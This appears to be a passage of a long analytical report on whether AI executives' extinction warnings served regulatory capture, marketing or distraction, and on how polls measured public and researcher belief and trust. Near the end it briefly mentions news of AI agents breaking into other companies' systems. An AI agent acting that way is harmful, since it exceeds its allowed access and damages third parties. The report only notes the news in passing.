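Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, made the opposite criticism. He supported the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators but thought the wait was too short. His group used a model to estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Such models involve a lot of guesswork, but the estimate makes it hard to see the wait as much of a barrier to anyone.

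### Good rules that help large companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei complained that advocating regulation got Anthropic accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". His frustration is understandable. The accusation is nearly impossible to escape, because any safety rule costs money and large companies can nearly always pay more easily than small ones.

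A rule can therefore favour incumbents and still be worth having. Drug trials are so expensive that small companies often sell their discoveries to large ones, yet few people would let a small company skip the trials. The bootleggers' support did not make Yandle's Baptists wrong about drink. A rule's merit depends on whether it reduces the danger enough to justify the loss of competition, and whether a different design would reduce the danger as much with less harm to competition. A government could pay for testing small developers' models, for example, and an agency could review its thresholds every year. Altman's proposal had neither feature, though it was only a sketch.

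Defenders of the companies sometimes conclude too much from the evidence about lobbying. Meta and Microsoft lobbied without warning of extinction, which shows that companies don't need such warnings to seek favourable rules. The companies that did give warnings may still have used them for that purpose.

### What each company's record shows

Google DeepMind has almost no lobbying record separate from Google's, and Google did not ask for the rules that the capture argument requires. In June 2023, two weeks after Hassabis signed the extinction statement, Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators to a "Department of AI", with a central body giving them technical help. It later opposed SB 1047. Hassabis's warnings may have been sincere, but they had little visible effect on what Google wanted from legislators.

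OpenAI asked in general terms for strict regulation but opposed or tried to soften the concrete rules that came closest to it. Critics could fairly accuse the company of welcoming regulation to win goodwill while resisting actual laws. Its record from 2022 to 2025 gives much less support to the charge that it wanted burdensome rules to crush competitors, and Altman's 2025 testimony is hard to reconcile with that charge.

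Anthropic sought more regulation than the other two companies, and a larger part in writing it. It weakened SB 1047 before helping it, and in 2026 it circulated a bill that would have limited what the government could do. It also opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws, which did it some political harm, and its November plan would bind Anthropic itself. According to *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei conceded in a post on X in early December that Anthropic should not have presented the leaked text as a seemingly complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support bills that followed his five principles and try to amend those that did not, and said that people would soon be able to see whether it had.

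## Were the warnings marketing, or a distraction from present harms?

Critics also accused the executives of advertising their products by calling them dangerous, and of drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. These charges often appear in the same article, but they need different evidence. By late 2026 some analysts thought talk of extinction helped AI companies with investors, though they offered impressions rather than measurements. The best experiments found no consistent evidence that such talk makes ordinary people care less about present harms, but we can infer little from them about its effect on legislators or newspaper editors.

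### The press in May 2023

Roose covered the extinction statement as straight news in the *New York Times*. Other outlets were more sceptical. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) was also a news story, but it ended by quoting the paper's columnist, who thought doomsaying served Altman's marketing. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation, though the foundation Open Philanthropy had published a grant of about $5 million to the center in 2022.

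The signatories may have hoped for free advertising, but a good deal of the coverage they got was hostile. Vice joked in its headline that the chief executives were "trying to find the guy who did this", and PC Gamer made a similar joke in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), dismissed the statement as a "look at me" by software people and said the real risks were global warming and nuclear weapons.

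### How a danger might sell a product

In March 2023, two months before the statement, the columnist Brian Merchant had made the fullest early case for the marketing charge in *Afraid of AI?*, published in the Los Angeles Times. Altman had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of his own technology. Merchant thought such remarks helped OpenAI by making ordinary people curious to try the service and making companies afraid of falling behind competitors who bought it. The second effect mattered more, because OpenAI probably expected most of its income to come from businesses. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that this kind of fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines were useful.

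This argument explains warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. A manager worried about competitors only has to believe that the software will replace a lot of labour to want to buy it. Merchant was also writing about a broader set of claims, including those in a paper by OpenAI and university researchers on how many occupations OpenAI's models might affect.

The day after the statement came out, Griffin (2023) called it "something like a reverse marketing campaign" in *The real reason companies are warning*. His reasoning was that most technology companies promise only to change their customers' lives, while these companies were claiming that they might end them. But he also thought the danger was "very real indeed". In Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, extended the marketing argument to governments. American officials who believed that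 AI could end humanity might conclude that they could not let China build it first, and so invest more and regulate less.

Warnings of extinction could help sell AI because the executives were describing a danger that would come from AI being extremely capable, and a system that could outwit humanity would presumably also be useful to a business. Airlines do not advertise crashes, but a crash is a failure of the aircraft. However, the warnings were about future systems, and a customer in 2023 was buying the existing one. Griffin described talking to ChatGPT as mostly "prattle and babble from a smart but stupid chatbot", and a buyer who had tried it would have known what it could do.

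Critics repeated the charge that the warnings were marketing in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The researcher insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning could be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that the warnings were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction.

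Other critics also accepted that the speakers were sincere. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowed Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He did not doubt the good faith of the Anthropic employees who had spoken out, however. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that the warnings were not just marketing, since the insiders believed them, but that this was no reason for anyone else to believe them.

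This version of the charge is more plausible than the one about cynical executives, but much less damaging. If sincere and insincere warnings about a powerful technology advertise it equally well, the advertising effect cannot help a listener tell them apart. An executive who believed in the danger could avoid the charge only by keeping quiet.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe what they say, they should stop building AI at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few stockholders. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, then explaining that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ford could prevent fires in its trucks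 by not making them, whereas Anthropic's own staff and customers would still be exposed to whatever its competitors built if it stopped building AI.

### Did the warnings bring in money?

To confirm the marketing charge, someone would have to show that investors or customers paid more because of the warnings. That is hard to show for 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares whose prices could be compared before and after 30 May, and investors were already rushing into AI because of ChatGPT. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused this. They think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about existential risk, and they are surely right about most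 of the funding.

An experiment could better test whether such warnings work as marketing. Researchers could show corporate buyers or fund managers the same product description, add a warning of extinction from the product's maker for half of them, and ask what they would pay.

The critics mostly rely on anecdotes. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* recalls that Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke openly about existential danger when they asked Peter Thiel and other investors to fund DeepMind, and got the money. The Markup's *Apocalypse Not* (2024) points to OpenAI's $80 billion valuation as a sign that sounding dangerous was "working really well". Neither case shows that the investors would have paid less without the warnings. They may have put up with the founders' fears because they wanted a share of a company that aimed to build human-level AI.

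Anthropic's pitch to investors in early 2023 supports this reading. According to TechCrunch, which obtained the document, Anthropic said that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch. In the passages TechCrunch quoted, Anthropic boasts about power, as one would expect if the warnings were marketing, but it is describing profits and market position, not extinction.

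Serazio's own research also suggests that companies do not expect warnings of extinction to attract consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies choose every word of a commercial, so commercials are a good guide to what they think will appeal to consumers. They might still use a different pitch for investors.

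More direct evidence about investors comes from September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said the question of whether a company might end civilization did not generally come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Peck also reported an argument that the danger might increase sales, because if AI is that threatening, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

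Singh's comment supports the charge that the warnings were marketing, but Sarma's does not, because warnings can't work as marketing to investors who ignore them. Both men were describing the mood among investors, and neither had measured how the warnings affected the price.

Anthropic published its prospectus the following month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the worst accidents might be beyond what any insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the section on risks had about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

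The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are hard to read as advertising. American law requires companies to disclose material risks, and shareholders can sue over what a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers tend to list every risk. But the prospectus was also partly promotional. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observed that Anthropic presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

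Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning in the prospectus did not frighten investors away. We cannot tell whether it attracted any, because Anthropic's extremely fast revenue growth was also a reason to buy the shares.

### What talk of doom cost the industry

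The warnings probably hurt the industry's reputation, whatever they did for fundraising. Capital Brief blames the founders for this and quotes Altman's remark at a 2015 conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. It says the remark was ill-advised even as a joke.

Investors also worried about the political consequences. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some feared the White House would respond to the warnings by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute their own stakes. In August 2026 Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* discussed a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI among the risks in its prospectus.

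The public had many other reasons to dislike AI, including worries about jobs, electricity bills and fake videos, so nobody can say how much of the backlash came from talk of extinction. A backlash also doesn't disprove the claim that the warnings were marketing, since advertising campaigns often go wrong.

### The charge of distraction

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the statement looked like a "media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from the harm companies were doing in its name. The harms she listed were polluted information, biased systems, exploited workers, surveillance at borders and the theft of creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought companies like OpenAI were steering attention away from whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the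 systems were legal. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, wondered why something had to threaten extinction to matter.

Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of language models. Merchant quoted her as saying that one of the biggest harms of such models came from claims that they had "human-competitive intelligence". If so, the warnings were adding to a present harm as well as distracting people from it.

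The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in a June 2023 editorial. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it argued that talk of doomsday encouraged countries to race one another and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

Calo suggested that companies had a financial motive to focus on extinction. Fixing bias or paying for environmental damage would cost them money now, whereas he expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to friendly laboratories. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta evidently expected California's SB 1047 to be costly when they opposed it a year later.

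The European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has the most developed version of the charge. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other. They blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a figure so large that present harms, including human rights violations, look unimportant by comparison. They also say that a danger of this kind is convenient for companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it does not.

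Loi and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, but people can worry about extinction without it. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also make a better objection, that the 1 percent is only somebody's opinion. The extinction statement does not depend on longtermism, since people could sign it without accepting any theory about future people.

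AlgorithmWatch also notes that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that in 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about extinction had access to a legislator, but not that Heinrich neglected other issues as a result.

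Critics repeated the charge in September 2026 with newer examples. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) raised concerns about data centres and the use of AI in war. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) raised concerns about regulators who had stopped functioning while the press obsessed over doomsday.

Hendrycks, who organized the extinction statement, answered the charge on Twitter the day it came out. He wrote that systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also important and urgent, that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk, likewise asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both. Calo's reply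 is that they can in theory, but "money and attention are finite", as the statement's use of the word "priority" implies. The disagreement is therefore partly an empirical one, about whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms.

### Testing the charge on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third on 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

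One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

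The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
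| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

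If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, that of impact in the second experiment, and the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

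In the third experiment, participants also thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Many participants were probably picturing something milder than the death of everyone alive, since anyone picturing that would rate it worse than job losses or misinformation.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants read five headlines once and gave their ratings in the same survey, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while legislators have limited time and editors have limited space on the front page. Hoes was more careful in the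 University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, likewise notes that the study leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### The argument, premise by premise

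Swoboda and colleagues wrote out the institutional side of the distraction charge as a formal argument. It holds that talk of existential risk has four effects, and that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of the group, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so they had some stake in the question.

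| Supposed effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more money could also pay for work on present harms |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives dominate debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and frightening the public would invite more regulation now |
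| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047; Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud |

They also argued that the four effects, even if real, would not necessarily cause a distraction, because attention is not always zero-sum. Interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches and the funding of ethics organizations. They conceded there might be "some" distraction. For instance, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

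The replies are strongest on legislation, where they cite actual decisions. A House of Lords committee also heard the warnings and was not distracted. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the claim about investment because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Critics can still reasonably reply that ChatGPT could also have increased interest in AI ethics, and that this interest might have grown faster if extinction had not been in the news. Rising attention to both subjects is therefore compatible with some distraction. Critics also need only one of the four effects to make their case.

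To settle the question, researchers would have to study how limited time and money were divided. They could count the hearing hours, regulatory staff and research grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after May 2023, and compare countries where the warnings received more attention with those where they received less.

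## Did the public and AI researchers accept the warnings and trust the speakers?

Most Americans polled in 2023 and 2026 agreed that AI might endanger humanity, and most also distrusted the people running AI companies. Many AI researchers thought there was a real chance of extinction, but few named it as their main worry, and most of one group of American professors thought the executives were disingenuous. None of these surveys shows that the executives' warnings frightened or persuaded anyone.

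### The public and the extinction statement in 2023

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the extinction statement was released, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,500 American adults whether they agreed with it. After adjusting the answers to match the population by age, education, party and other characteristics, the group estimated that 59 percent of adults agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities has ties to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

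Agreeing with the sentence required even less of respondents than signing it had required of the executives. In the same poll, an estimated 68 percent worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the sentence might not support specific policies based on it.

This poll measured only whether people accepted the threat, but a follow-up indirectly checks whether they trusted the speakers. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to 1,101 new people and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The largest group, 36 percent, thought other problems mattered more, often climate change. Another 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet.

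Distrust of the signatories does not appear among the themes. The researchers created a separate category for the objection that AI has no physical body, which only two people raised, so they would probably have noticed if more than a handful had accused the signatories of self-interest. The closest published comment is that "these people" watch too many science fiction films, which questions their judgement rather than their motives. However, the question was about the sentence, and many respondents may not have known who had signed it. People who rejected the warning in 2023 seem mostly to have disagreed with its claim, but this does not show that they trusted the executives.

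In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters online for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Of these voters, 70 percent agreed with the extinction statement and 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, so at least 52 percent held both views (70 plus 82, minus 100).

The institute used the poll to announce its launch. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had set it up to advocate policies against extreme risks from AI, and its stated mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". It also planned to use its polls to press lawmakers to act. Because the institute set out to show that the public was concerned, its polls deserve some caution, even when a reputable firm asks the questions. The institute's press release was also careless, giving the share of voters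 who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent in one place and 86 percent in another.

The question behind the 82 percent figure was whether executives should regulate AI, not whether they were telling the truth about the danger. Altman had agreed with the 82 percent on this question two months earlier, when he told the Senate that the government should regulate companies like his. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 56 percent of the same voters supported a federal agency for AI and 14 percent did not, so many evidently wanted roughly what Altman had asked for, whatever they thought of him.

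### Sincere but not trusted

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Amodei called for slower development. Only Politico's poll asked directly whether AI leaders believed what they were saying. The London firm Public First conducted it online with 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. About half thought that leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

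The marketing theory, though common among commentators, was therefore a minority view among the public. But Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went too far in concluding that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying", because someone can think that Amodei means what he says and still think he is wrong. "Terrified" is also a strong word for a 63 percent majority that includes people who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the figure is 37 percent.

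Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, measured trust more directly. It found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", and only 3 percent had a lot. At least 47 percent of Americans were therefore concerned about human survival but had little or no trust in the people who had been warning them about it.

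The two polls together suggest that many Americans think the executives are sincere but don't trust them. If about half the public believed the leaders meant their warnings, and only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in them, then at least a quarter or so must have thought them sincere without trusting them much. This estimate is rough because it combines different samples and assumes that opinion changed little between the polls. A person can believe that Altman really fears what his company is building and, partly for that reason, not want him in charge of it.

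Distrust of the companies might increase fear of the technology. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless has an extra reason to expect a disaster, even if better-run companies could have built the same systems safely. If so, a company that damaged its reputation could make its warning more believable.

The people the public trusts least have some of the best information about AI. Axios pointed out that month that AI laboratories work with models weeks before anyone else sees them, so their staff are often warning about progress that the public and the government cannot see.

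Many people distrusted politicians and the government as well as the companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 39 percent said that neither political party could be trusted to handle AI well and only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. A year earlier, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center had discussed similar findings with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. In Pew's surveys, neither the public nor AI experts trusted companies or the government to regulate the technology. The low ratings for AI executives may therefore partly reflect a general distrust of powerful institutions.

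The AP-NORC poll used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which usually makes a sample more representative than one of volunteers. It found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These answers could reflect a fear of extinction, but also a fear of losing one's job.

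CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Harming people is much less severe than ending the species, so this poll too is only weak evidence that the public accepted the extinction warning.

### A danger that few voters put first

Many voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't consider it a top issue. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument took in late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the first view without ranking AI that highly, which leaves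 about 2 percent who did both.

This result is strange if the voters meant what they said. Some may have thought it was pointless to vote on extinction because nobody could prevent it. Others were probably giving a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Either way, the poll counts against the view that the securitizing move succeeded with the public, because these voters agreed with the alarming part of the claim but continued to worry about other things.

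### What computer scientists thought of the executives

Pollsters asked only one group of experts, American computer science professors, directly about the executives' honesty. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) found that 56 percent of respondents at leading research universities considered the leaders of AI companies "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. According to Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*, 216 professors answered an online survey sent by email between 25 and 30 October. Some of them may have been thinking of Andrew Ng's accusation against the large companies, which he made the same month.

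With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 7 points even if the sample was random. The question was also about regulation, not danger. A professor could have called Altman disingenuous because she thought he was asking for rules he expected to suit OpenAI, while still believing that he was afraid of superintelligence.

The same partners had surveyed 213 professors that summer, whose answers on the danger itself were more divided. Like the voters, many professors worried about control of AI but did not want to leave it to the companies. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported that only about one in five was sure AI would stay under human control. Just one in six thought AI could not or should not be regulated, and only a handful trusted the private sector to regulate itself. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023) added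 that the professors did not highly trust any single person to deal with AI, though they ranked President Biden above each of the technology chiefs.

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A 5 percent chance of such an outcome is serious enough to suggest that the executives' warning was not far outside the opinion of the field.

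A University College London survey seems at first to contradict this. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered, "Our survey suggests not". Her team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, and another 4.0 percent mentioned alignment and control, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

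But Karanam's conclusion doesn't follow from a question about what worried researchers most. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. The survey is good evidence that extinction did not dominate researchers' thinking, but weak evidence about whether they believed the warnings.

Researchers in industry and academia mentioned existential risk about equally often, so working for a company seems to have made little difference. The answers also contain some evidence on trust. Power concentration, profit-driven development and the conduct of technology companies together made up about 9 percent of mentions, though some answers may be counted more than once. That is slightly more than existential risk and alignment combined. Another 5.1 percent worried most about hype.

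### How the wording changes the result

The table lists the main figures in order of date.

| When | Who answered | Threat acceptance | Speaker trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | About 2,500 US adults (Rethink Priorities) | 59% agreed with the extinction statement; 26% disagreed | No figure |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters (Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and YouGov) | 70% agreed with the extinction statement | 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI |
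| October 2023 | 216 US computer science professors (Axios) | No figure | 56% called company leaders disingenuous in their calls for regulation |
| Published 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers worldwide (Karanam) | 3.4% named existential risk as their biggest worry | No figure |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 US voters (Jain) | 27% thought extinction from AI likely | No figure |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults (Politico, in The Express Tribune) | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About half thought leaders believed their warnings; 26% called them marketing |
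| Published 18 September 2026 | US adults (CBS News) | Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people | No figure |
| 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults (AP-NORC, in Labow) | 64% thought AI was developing too fast | No figure |
| Published 30 September 2026 | US adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival | 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders |

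The polls in the third column asked different questions, so their results can't be read as a trend. A voter who has always thought there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, and she might well tell Politico that the risk is moderate, since few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. She would also agree with the extinction statement. With the same belief throughout, she would count as accepting the threat in three of these polls but not in The Argument's.

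A survey's answer format can affect its results as much as the question does. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from verbal categories, and an estimated 66 percent considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100, and it estimated that only 13 percent of adults would answer zero. The mean answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent and the most common was about 1 percent. A journalist could accurately report any of these three as the public's estimate, but each would give readers a very different impression.

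The wording of a question also affects experts' answers. Grace and colleagues asked some of the AI researchers they surveyed a narrower question, about the chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a similar disaster. The median answer was 10 percent, twice as high as for the broader question. It should not have been higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

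A condition in a survey question can also make the result more alarming. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that such AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect developers to use proper safeguards could give that answer without expecting any harm.

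Respondents may also have been thinking of a different danger from the one the pollsters meant. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Much of the public therefore feared something closer to the biological weapons in Amodei's 2023 testimony than to the superintelligence in Altman's post.

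### Did the executives' words cause the fear?

The September 2026 polls came soon after dramatic warnings, but they did not establish which warnings respondents had heard or whether these had changed their minds. Politico's pollsters began work the day after newspapers reported Amodei's call for a slowdown. News of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems was also circulating at the time, and this news and people's own experience of AI could also have influenced their answers. To measure a change, a pollster would at least have needed to ask the same question beforehand.

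In its headline, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) attributed Americans' fear to AI CEOs. It cited an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, fewer than viewed the immigration agency ICE positively. The poll shows that AI was unpopular, but not whether Altman's remarks were the cause.

The few comparisons over time point to small effects or have several explanations. Rethink Priorities asked the same question about everyday worry over AI in April and June 2023, before and after Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In September 2026, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However, both questions were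 about daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. The June 2023 poll also came so soon after the statement that many people would not have heard of it.

Pew found a much larger change over a longer period. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. The executives issued their warnings during those months, but millions of people also used a capable chatbot for the first time as ChatGPT spread. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

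*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the November 2025 paper on how to mobilize the public, found "little strong evidence" that the extinction statement and similar warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose following news reports about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking with chatbots.

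Searches are a crude measure of interest, because people who hear about a danger on the news may never look it up. The paper also included a more direct test, in which researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last. The test only compared messages with each other, so warnings of extinction may still have had some effect. The Seismic Foundation, which led the work, wants the public to demand action on AI, including on existential risk, so its finding is more credible than the same finding would be from a group that dismissed the danger.

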